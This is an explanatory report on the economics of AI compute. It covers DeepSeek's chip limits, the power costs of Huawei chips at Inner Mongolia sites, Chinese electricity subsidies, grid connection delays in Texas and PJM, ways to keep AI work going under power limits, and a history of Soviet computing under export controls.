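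### Serving users or training the next model

Chips that serve users can't train a model at the same time. DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 35% utilisation it achieved with V3, that would occupy about 3,600 H800s for 90 days. At the decode speed in DeepSeek's blog figures for R1, the same chips could generate roughly 575 billion tokens a day, or 1,000 each for 575 million people, if demand were constant and processing prompts took no compute. Short chats therefore need little compute compared with a training run. Long documents and agents need much more, which helps to explain why DeepSeek limited length instead of closing the chatbot to new users.

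Serving users brings in revenue and helps keep them loyal, but a company that postpones training may have a weaker model to sell next year. DeepSeek reportedly put training first when it set its November limits. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages had repeatedly slowed research and new releases over the past year.

Developers can reduce the conflict between training and inference by matching work to hardware. Scattered groups of older chips can handle inference, which leaves the large, well-connected clusters for pre-training. Reinforcement learning involves both kinds of work, because the model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them. Chips that serve users during the day could generate those answers at night.

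Training V5 on Ascend would make the conflict worse, because each 950DT that DeepSeek used for training would be unavailable to serve users. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 domestic chips, but the first part may not open until the end of 2027 or early 2028.

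## What does less efficient hardware cost in electricity?

DeepSeek plans to build a data centre in Inner Mongolia, a northern Chinese region with cheap and plentiful electricity. Huawei already runs a large campus of Ascend chips there, at Horinger. For the same peak computing power, those chips draw about two and a half times as much electricity as the Nvidia chips in one of the biggest American clusters. The extra power adds only a few percent to the site's yearly cost, because the equipment costs far more than the electricity.

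### Horinger and Colossus 2

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which the group updated on 6 November 2026, the campus has about 81,000 H100e of Ascend 910B and 910C chips on 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 is a cluster of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1.112 million H100e on 946 megawatts in August, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave 946 megawatts on 6 November. The power behind each H100e is therefore:

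Horinger = 170 megawatts ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kilowatts

Colossus 2 = 946 megawatts ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 0.85 kilowatts

ratio ≈ 2.5

Epoch AI estimates IT power at both sites from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips' published power draw. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. But it bases power and computing on the same chip specifications, so an error in the size of a site tends to shift both numbers in the same direction, and the ratio depends mostly on the makers' data sheets. SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix give a similar ratio of 2.3 against Nvidia's GB200 rack, though those figures also rely on published speeds.

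The ratio also depends on which Ascend chip a site uses. A campus in Ulanqab has 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Epoch AI thinks it uses only 910Cs, which would mean 1.8 kilowatts per H100e, or 2.1 times the Colossus 2 figure. At Horinger, Epoch AI expects a building of newer 950DTs to add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts in early 2028, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, more than four times the Colossus 2 figure. The newer chip presumably uses more power per H100e because Huawei gave it faster memory and links, which use power but don't count towards H100e.

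For inference, electricity per token is a better measure than electricity per peak operation. *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, the Turkish outlet Harici's account of a November 2025 Financial Times report, cites experts who estimate that Chinese chips need 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. The H20 is from an older generation than the Blackwell chips in Colossus 2, so the gap with Nvidia's current products is probably wider.

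### Electricity's share of the total cost

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion. If the equipment lasts five years and power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour:

electricity = 170,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $75 million a year

capital = $6.4 billion ÷ 5 ≈ $1.28 billion a year

electricity's share = 75 ÷ (75 + 1,280) ≈ 5.5%

This calculation leaves out cooling and assumes that the computers draw their full 170 megawatts all year. The two simplifications roughly cancel out. If the computers drew 80% of that power on average and the site had a PUE of 1.25, the electricity bill would be the same.

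The share changes with the price of power and the life of the equipment. Fortune (2026) gives 5 cents as the lowest price in western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, and 25 cents as the price in Beijing or Shanghai. The Financial Times journalists Olcott and Wu (2026), in Al Bayan's *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات*, put Beijing at only about 0.80 yuan, or 12 cents. The table covers all three prices:

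| Equipment life | 5 cents per kWh | 12 cents | 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| 5 years | 5.5% | 12% | 23% |
| 8 years | 9% | 18% | 32% |

Chip-limited developers keep old chips in service, so they tend to fall near the bottom of the table. Electricity becomes a large part of their costs only if they also pay big-city prices for it.

The capital cost is the weakest number here. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies a flat $38 billion per gigawatt to every site, regardless of country or chips, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. Horinger's $6.4 billion is its 170 megawatts multiplied by that standard price, so it doesn't reflect what Huawei paid. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* cites experts who say building a data centre in China costs about a fifth as much as in America.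 If that applies to Horinger's buildings, and if its servers cost half of Epoch AI's standard price, which is only a guess, the campus would have cost $2.6 billion and electricity's share over five years would be about 12%.

Local officials give much higher shares. Cao Zhanwei, who runs a business-services centre in Horinger, says electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data centre's operating costs (Yuan and Guo, 2026, *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge*). The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, citing a promotional release by the city of Hohhot, reports that China Mobile's computing centre there paid about 290 million yuan ($43 million) for electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses.

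Both sets of figures can be right, because operating costs presumably exclude spending on chips and buildings. At the city's price of 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, China Mobile's bill would cover an average draw of 92 megawatts. With a PUE of 1.25, that would power about 74 megawatts of computers. Those computers would cost $2.8 billion at Epoch AI's standard price, or $560 million a year over five years, and electricity would be about 7% of the total. An operator that owns only the building and rents it to companies with their own chips will care much more about power prices than its tenants do.

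### What the inefficiency costs

If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the campus would need about 69 megawatts, and its electricity bill would fall from $75 million to $30 million a year. The inefficiency therefore costs about $44 million a year, which is 3% of the site's yearly cost at Epoch AI's standard price and 7% at the lower estimate.

Cheap power doesn't fully make up for this. American industrial customers paid an average of 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to Harici. At that price, a year's electricity for each H100e in Colossus 2 would cost about $680, compared with $920 at Horinger. Horinger would need power at 3.7 cents to match it. (Colossus 2 runs partly on its own gas turbines, so its real price may differ.)

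China also has enough electricity to run far more of these chips than it can make. At 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 would need 1.8 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling, they would use about 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, so running all of these chips for a year would use about 0.2% of that. Even at the 950DT's 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, they would use 0.3%. More efficient chips would save Huawei's customers some money, but China as a whole needs more chips.

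Efficiency will matter more if chip production grows. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At today's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, that one year's output would need 25 to 38 gigawatts, more than the 24 gigawatts of capacity in all the data centres now operating in China, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Olcott and Wu. Chips made in 2030 should use less power per operation, though by this measure the 950DT uses more than the earlier 910C.

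### Subsidies for domestic chips

Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia or other foreign ones. Harici reports that the cuts followed complaints from several technology companies about the cost of running Huawei and Cambricon chips, and that some provinces offer incentives worth about a year of a data centre's operating costs. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* and Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) give the same account, but all three rely on a single Financial Times report.

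A 50% discount on electricity more than covers the extra power that domestic chips use compared with the H20. A site that needs 1.5 times the power at half the price pays three-quarters as much for electricity per token as an unsubsidised H20 site. It would still pay about a quarter more per unit of peak computing than a site using Blackwell chips at the same tariff.

The discount is small next to the cost of the chips. Halving Horinger's bill would save $37 million a year, less than 3% of its yearly cost at Epoch AI's standard price. Few companies would choose a worse chip for that saving. Beijing's direct orders probably affect their choice much more. The government banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips in September 2025 and barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025).

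The price sites now pay is uncertain. Harici expected the subsidies to bring it to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour in these provinces, but several reports in 2026 put ordinary prices in Inner Mongolia at 0.32 to 0.36 yuan, and it is unclear whether those already include a discount. Some of the provinces may also struggle to keep funding the subsidies. Guizhou ranked 30th among Chinese provinces for debt relative to revenue in 2024, according to Taiwanese researchers cited by The Next Web.

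### Moving computing west

The subsidies are part of a wider effort to build data centres near sources of power. China's government announced its "East Data, West Computing" programme in 2021 and launched it in 2022. The programme encourages companies to build in the west and north, near large wind and solar farms, and to send work there from the crowded eastern cities. Western sites take jobs that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage, while services that must respond at once stay in the east (Ye (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*).

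The programme has changed where companies build. More than half of China's data-centre projects are now in the north and north-west, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF, cited in Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*. The firm expects the region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centres by 2028.

Cold weather also makes a low PUE easier to reach. Ulanqab's average temperature is 4.3°C, and operators there can cool their servers with outside air for nearly ten months a year. China's average PUE was 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan, and the government wanted large sites to reach 1.25 by 2025. At a site like Horinger, lowering PUE from 1.48 to 1.25 would save 39 megawatts, or $17 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

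The energy plan that the government released in June 2026 goes further, bringing AI's power demand into national energy strategy for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) explains that the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build, while the new one treats computing as electricity demand that planners can place where wind and solar farms produce more than the grid can take. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the highest curtailment.

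The plan also promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data centre over a dedicated line. Centrin Data, an operator in Ulanqab, has such a line, 16 kilometres long, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Olcott and Wu that the arrangement lowers costs because companies avoid fees for using the state grid.

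The government requires data centres to get 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade. Officials say Horinger's sites have already passed that share, and the cloud company UCloud claims about 80% for its site in Ulanqab. But CBS News reports that fossil fuels are still Ulanqab's main source of power. Inner Mongolia has 117 gigawatts of wind turbines and about 130 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants, most of them coal-fired. Data centres run day and night but wind varies, so a site that buys mostly wind power over a year probably still uses coal power when there is little wind.

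Wind power that would otherwise be wasted costs almost nothing, but it is uneconomical to run data centres only when it is available. Spread over a full year of operation, Horinger's capital cost is about 86 cents for every kilowatt-hour its computers use, or 35 cents at the lower estimate. Switching the chips off to avoid paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power would waste far more money than it saved.

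Shifting work to cheaper hours makes sense only for chips that would otherwise sit idle for part of the day. A company might move overnight batch jobs to the afternoon, when surplus wind and solar power has pushed electricity prices below zero in Shandong and Sichuan. Grid operators have also tested brief reductions in demand. In August 2026, 11 computing centres in northern Hebei freed more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes during an evening peak, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026).

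### The Ulanqab sites

Ulanqab, a city of under two million people, has become the programme's busiest building site. Companies have committed to about 15 gigawatts of capacity there, an executive at a large company in the area told Olcott and Wu. The city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. That is an average of about 0.5 gigawatts, so most of the 15 gigawatts doesn't exist yet.

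The largest operating site for which Epoch AI gives figures is a 221-megawatt campus run by VNET, a Chinese data-centre company, possibly for ByteDance. Epoch AI expects it to reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. The renewable energy company Envision opened another campus in August and plans to expand it to more than two gigawatts and a million AI chips, but it hasn't named the chips or said how much of the site is running.

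DeepSeek's site is less certain. The best first-hand evidence is the company's job advertisements for data-centre staff in Ulanqab, which CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave the 2027–28 opening date and the figure of 160,000 chips, and described a site of roughly one gigawatt. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that the chips would be Ascend 950DTs, all for inference. Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models there, so the chips to train V5 would have to come from somewhere else unless the plan has changed.

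Those 160,000 chips would use only part of the site's power. Epoch AI's projection for the new Horinger building implies about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT, or about 280 megawatts in total. Using a full gigawatt would take around 560,000 chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 for all its customers in 2026, so the power could be ready years before enough chips are available.

### Empty racks, distance and grid connections

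Many data centres in western China already have space for chips that haven't arrived. Ulanqab has built 720,000 server racks and put 460,000 of them, or 64%, into operation. In the Horinger area, about 76% of racks are in use. Some of the empty racks are probably new and still being fitted out, but a chip shortage would also leave racks empty. Mint's *China's AI power play* reports that the unused capacity has raised fears of overbuilding.

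Distance is a smaller obstacle for AI than for many other services. A signal takes less than 5 milliseconds to travel between Ulanqab and Beijing, and Alibaba allows 100 milliseconds between tokens. A site 3,000 kilometres away would add only about 15 milliseconds each way, which a chatbot's users wouldn't notice. The delay matters more for programs that exchange many short messages with a database in another city, because it recurs with each message.

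Moving the electricity to the east instead is difficult. Ye says provinces trade little green power partly because wind and solar output varies and long-distance lines are expensive. Water is also scarce in the west, and large data centres often need a lot of it for cooling. Gansu and Ningxia have set stricter limits on water use, and an industry official in Ulanqab told Olcott and Wu that water supply could become a problem as the city's data centres expand.

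Even in China, a developer can run short of power at a particular site. In northern Hebei, next to Beijing, data centres already use more than 10% of the grid's electricity. New sites there wait at least three to five years to connect to high-voltage substations, says Wang Zesen of the regional grid company's research institute. National totals don't show these delays, and forecasts of computing's electricity use differ widely. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 6% of China's electricity, while BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 329 billion, or 2.4%. Both forecasts imply similar total electricity use for the country, so the gap comes almost entirely from their estimates for computing. If the official figure is right, grid connections could hold back some Chinese developers before 2030, as they already do in northern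 Virginia and Dublin.

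## How is AI work kept going where the grid is the limit?

In much of the United States and Europe, companies that can order the best chips still wait years for enough electricity, as data centres in northern Hebei do. While they wait, or instead of waiting, these companies generate their own power, agree to use less when the grid is under strain, run chips below full speed and spread work over several sites. They also replace working older chips that a company short of chips would keep.

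### What a year's wait costs

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years. Running at full capacity on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month. Opening a year late would lower its lifetime value by about $550 million, or 5.5%. The loss is much smaller than a year's revenue because most of that revenue is only delayed. Doubling the price of electricity would lower the value by less, $441 million, so a developer would do better to pay double for power than to wait a year for it at the normal price.

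A typical project takes an estimated 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Germany's grid is so congested that some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium. If a month's delay costs as much in Germany as in the American model, the extra 18 months compared with the United States would cost about $825 million. In Britain, a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. The British average of 34 months is shorter because it includes sites that generate their own power.

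These are rough medians that leave out early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, started its first 147 megawatts after 13 months.

### Texas and the PJM region

The American figure of 24 months dates from June 2026 and mostly applies to places with helpful regulators, such as Texas. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that had asked for grid connections. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, suspended its first joint study of large projects the same day and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits.

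Texas resumed permits on 16 November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT had until 10 December to report its findings. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

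The Texas queue is less alarming than its size suggests. In August it held more than 1,800 requests for 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand. Kern (2026) explains in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that some companies request power in several places for one project, and that a 2025 state law now makes them disclose the duplicates. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and 128 in the next, and excluded 302 from the study. The top tier alone would still raise the state's peak demand by more than 70%.

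PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., as well as northern Virginia's data centres. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The July 2026 auction for 2028–29 secured 138,318 megawatts (PJM, 2026). Some areas had arranged another 10,864 megawatts outside the auction, but the total was still 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement. That requirement allows for one supply emergency in ten years, so the shortfall leaves smaller reserves and raises the risk of blackouts without making them certain. PJM had also missed its target in the previous auction, for the first time in its history.

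Forecast peak demand had grown by about 2,000 megawatts since that auction, but new and upgraded plants added only 525 megawatts. In 2025, a new plant in the region took more than eight years to go from application to operation, up from less than two in 2008, according to the essay *The Mirror Scarcity*. PJM has asked federal regulators to let it study plants and data centres together, which would cut the study time from two years to one. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* also reports that the data-centre industry's trade group fears combining the studies could lengthen delays.

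High prices do little to discourage data centres. The July auction ended at its price cap of $325 per megawatt-day. At that price, a 100-megawatt site would pay about $12 million a year for capacity, or about 0.5% of the revenue in the Carnegie model.

PJM therefore wants to buy new capacity separately, under contracts of up to 15 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) suspended the plan for five months, partly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the costs, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM (2026) now hopes to start buying on 1 March 2027. Analysts at Jefferies say the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers (cited in Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility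 risks*). Much of the shortfall may therefore come from data centres that nobody will build. Existing sites that are waiting for a power line or transformer will still need one.

### Generating power on site

A developer can install gas turbines or engines beside its data centre to start operating before the grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup. Kern finds that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a customer. Examples include the Abilene campus, where Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September, which Epoch AI estimates at about 618 megawatts, and a power plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without the grid. This is one journalist's reading of a few projects, but it fits the incentives in the Carnegie model.

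Suppose power from on-site turbines costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power. For a site that draws 100 megawatts all year:

extra cost = 100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $44 million a year

The operator could pay this for ten years and still spend less than a one-year delay would cost it.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. If each turbine supplies 25 megawatts and works 95% of the time, a 100-megawatt site with four turbines would have full power only 81% of the time. A fifth turbine would raise that to 98% and a sixth to 99.8%, so a reliable plant may need 50% more capacity than the site uses. Operators can install fewer spares if they slow the chips when a turbine fails.

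Developers who generate power on site still face regulators. Gas plants need air permits, so the Texas permit pause affected them too. The first data-centre permit after the pause was an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project, whose opponents complain about water use and energy bills.

PJM has also proposed a 50-megawatt limit, with some exemptions, on how much on-site power a customer can subtract from its grid use, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A 200-megawatt site that generates 150 megawatts itself would then count as a 150-megawatt grid customer instead of a 50-megawatt one. PJM would have to plan for the larger figure because the site's turbines might fail on the hottest day of the year, but the rule would make a grid connection less attractive for sites that mostly supply themselves.

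### Agreeing to use less at peak times

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so the grid has spare capacity most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much new demand the existing American system could serve if the new customers cut their use in those hours. Facilities Dive reports the study's estimate that 22 grid regions with 95% of the country's demand could take on 76 gigawatts if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly use, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%.

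Those percentages equal about 22 and 88 hours of complete shutdown a year, although a site would usually cut only part of its use for a longer time. The Carnegie revenue figure shows what this would cost a 100-megawatt site:

revenue per hour = $200 million ÷ 730 ≈ $274,000

cost at 0.25% = 22 × $274,000 ≈ $6 million a year

cost at 1% = 88 × $274,000 ≈ $24 million a year

Over twelve years, the higher figure adds up to about $290 million, roughly half the cost of opening a year late. That total would be lower if the site had backup power or could postpone some of the work. But the Duke estimate concerns total power supply in each region, and a particular site might still need a new power line.

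Some evidence suggests that AI data centres can cut their power use on request. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI lowered the power draw of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours, mainly by slowing or pausing jobs that could tolerate a delay. The August 2026 test in northern Hebei was much larger, freeing more than 100 megawatts. Both were short demonstrations that don't show how often customers would accept interruptions over a whole summer.

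American grid operators are now writing such cuts into their rules. Under a 2025 Texas law, customers of 75 megawatts or more have duties to reduce their use, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, offers customers an interruptible connection for up to seven years while they wait for a permanent one.

PJM proposes to connect some customers sooner if they can cut their use within five minutes of an order. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. The Hebei centres took about ten minutes, so they wouldn't have qualified. FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM wants several of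 its new rules to take effect in March 2027.

Some of these offers make little sense for AI. The Southwest Power Pool has also proposed a service that would cut off customers' power entirely whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site in the Carnegie model earns about $2.70 from each kilowatt-hour, so for each one it couldn't use, it would lose about a hundred times that threshold price.

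Data centres can also harm the grid by disconnecting suddenly. On 22 July 2026, after a routine disturbance on a transmission line, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centres in the PJM region switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) reports that the switch affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid, but that operators handled it safely. PJM has since proposed rules to keep large computing sites connected during such disturbances. These sites had enough backup generation to cover more than half of the forecast 6.8-gigawatt shortfall, if their owners could switch over gradually and on request. However, air-quality rules often restrict how many hours diesel generators may run, which limits how much a grid operator can rely on them.

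### Running chips below full power

A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, so its power draw rises much more steeply than its speed. The last few percent of speed take the most extra power. An operator can set a power cap, and the chip then slows itself to stay under it.

Samsi and colleagues measured the effect in *From Words to Watts* (2023), using a 65-billion-parameter model on Nvidia A100 chips. Lowering the cap from 250 watts to 175 made inference 6.7% slower and cut its energy use by about 23%. At 150 watts inference was 19.5% slower, so most of the easy savings came first. The figures for the 175-watt cap imply:

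average power per chip = 0.77 ÷ 1.067 ≈ 72% of the original

chips on the same power = 1 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.39 times as many

output on the same power = 1.39 ÷ 1.067 ≈ 1.30 times as much

A power-limited operator could thus produce 30% more if it had 39% more chips. For a chip-limited operator with cheap electricity, the same power cap would only reduce output, by 6%.

The real gain is smaller because the cap doesn't reduce the power the rest of the server uses. If the chips account for 60% of a server's draw, the operator can fit only 20% more servers and gains about 13% in output. For a 100-megawatt Blackwell site, 20% more servers and networking would cost about $520 million at Epoch AI's standard price of $26 billion per gigawatt. The additional output would earn about $25 million a month, so they would pay for themselves in about 21 months. This assumes that Blackwell chips respond to a cap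 as A100s do. The result would differ for training, which depends more on arithmetic speed.

### Moving work to other hours and places

A grid connection has a fixed maximum, and a site that serves users rarely reaches it at night. If a site with a 100-megawatt connection raises its average draw from 70 megawatts to 90, it gets 29% more electricity through the same connection. Operators can do this by scheduling work that can wait for hours when user demand is low. During a summer peak, they can stop that work first and keep chatbots running.

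Moving work to another region takes spare chips as well as spare power there, though a chatbot's users wouldn't notice the distance. Keeping 100 megawatts of servers idle in case another site has to shut down would tie up about $2.6 billion. It is much cheaper to use servers in other regions when demand there is low, for example by sending part of Virginia's early-evening traffic to the west coast, where it is still afternoon. This can relieve a few hours of strain on the grid, but it doesn't make up for a missing grid connection.

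### Training one model at several sites

Pre-training a large model can need more power than any one grid connection supplies. A developer may have 100 megawatts at each of several sites, but in ordinary training all the chips must combine their parameter changes after every step.

DeepSeek's V3 shows why distance is a problem. A training step took 19.9 seconds, and the changes to its 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 1.34 terabytes. A line between two sites that carries 100 gigabits a second would need 107 seconds to send them. If the chips waited for each exchange, the share of time they spent working would be:

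| Speed of the line between sites | Exchange after every step | After every 100 steps | After every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 terabit a second | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 terabits a second | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A company with its own high-capacity fibre can keep training in the ordinary way across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. OpenAI has also said it pre-trained GPT-4.5 at more than one data centre. Neither company published the number of chips at each site or how much splitting the work slowed training.

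Developers without such links can let the sites work alone for longer. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for a few hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start.
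4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the original copy as if it were one large training step, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and begin again.

The exchange in step 4 is as large as in ordinary training but happens hundreds of times less often. However, the copies diverge as they train on different text, and their average can be worse than a single model trained on all the text. The divergence grows with the number of sites and the time between exchanges.

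In DeepMind's original tests, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Those models had at most 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth of V3's size. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using up to 14 groups of chips on three continents. Communication between the groups slowed the chips to about 83% of the speed they would otherwise have reached, or about 96% when all the groups were in the United States.

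Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, followed in March 2026. Its developers trained it over the ordinary internet with a variant of the method and described the run as the largest of its kind. By the formula used for DeepSeek's models, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or 5% of the number used to pre-train V4-Pro. These projects used scattered groups of chips from many contributors, which is a harder test than linking two or three large data centres. But they didn't train the same model at one site for comparison, so the loss of quality at their scale has not been measured.

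For a power-limited company, even a sizeable loss of efficiency would be acceptable. If it trained one model across two equal sites, with the chips in each working 97% of the time and 10% more training needed to make up for drift between the sites, the pair would still train 2 × 0.97 ÷ 1.1 = 1.76 times as fast as one site alone. Sites that exchange updates rarely can also pause separately. If one had to cut its power use for two hours on a hot afternoon, the other could continue and wait for it at the next exchange.

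### Replacing chips that still work

A developer that has used up its connection can get more computing power from the same electricity by buying more efficient chips. Take a site with 100 megawatts for its computers, all of it occupied by Nvidia H100s. Assume that each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and network, and that Blackwell chips draw 0.85 kilowatts per H100e, as in Colossus 2:

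keep the H100s = 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71,000 H100e

replace them = 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 0.85 ≈ 118,000 H100e

Replacing the H100s with Blackwell chips raises the site's computing power by 65%. If the site earns $200 million a month with Blackwell chips and revenue is proportional to computing power, it earns about $121 million with the H100s, so the swap adds $79 million a month. New servers and networks cost $2.6 billion at Epoch AI's standard price. The added revenue would cover that in 33 months, or 36 if the site had to close for two months during the swap. Selling the H100s to a company with spare electricity would shorten the payback period, as would any advantages of Blackwell chips not reflected in H100e, such as faster memory.

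Whether to replace the H100s depends on the price of computing. If that price halved, the swap would add only about $40 million a month and take five and a half years to pay off. The equipment may not last that long, so the operator might keep its H100s. It would replace older chips sooner. An A100 server draws about 2.6 kilowatts per H100e, so 100 megawatts of A100s provide only about 38,000 H100e. Replacing them would triple the site's computing power, and the new chips would pay for themselves in about 19 months at the original price of computing.

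Now suppose that the owner of the H100 site can get only 20,000 H100e of new Blackwell chips, which draw 17 megawatts. Its choice depends on whether it can get more power:

no extra power = 83,000 ÷ 1.4 + 20,000 ≈ 79,000 H100e

17 megawatts of extra power = 71,000 + 20,000 = 91,000 H100e

Without extra power, the operator must unplug about 12,000 working H100s to make room. An operator that is short of chips but has spare power would keep them running. The extra 17 megawatts would cost about $7 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the 12,000 H100s would earn about $250 million at the revenue assumed above.

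## What happened to computer industries cut off from the best chips?

Others lost access to the fastest computing hardware before Chinese AI developers did. The Soviet Union was under Western export controls for four decades, Chinese supercomputing centres lost Intel's processors in 2015, and Russia lost foreign chip manufacturing in 2022. The Soviet Union copied American computers by the thousand but stayed seven to ten years behind. Chinese engineers built only a few supercomputers, but these beat every American one. Russia has found no replacement, and its AI supercomputers still use Nvidia chips from before the war.

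### The Soviet Union copies IBM

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee in Paris that kept a shared list of goods, including fast computers, that its members would not freely sell to communist countries. Politics and trade loosened or tightened the limits over the years. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis on the 1960s, that changes in the controls changed Soviet policy. American companies shipped $2,000 worth of electronic computers and parts to the Soviet Union in 1966 and $1.08 million worth in 1967, according to Monoskop's *Computing and cybernetics in CEE*, an online timeline. The 1967 total would have bought about one good-sized mainframe. As late as 1977, the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell Soviet weather forecasters its Cyber 76, one of the fastest American machines.

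Soviet engineers could design good computers themselves. Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, performed about a million operations a second, a third as many as the fastest American computer of the time. But Soviet factories built only 355 in nineteen years, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, a forum article whose production figures may be only approximate. Soviet institutes also designed many incompatible machines, so a program written for one rarely ran on another.

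IBM had solved that problem in 1964 with System/360, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) explains that its modular design and well-documented standards made it easy to clone. American companies such as Amdahl later cloned it too. A copy would also give Soviet planners access to the world's largest collection of business and scientific software.

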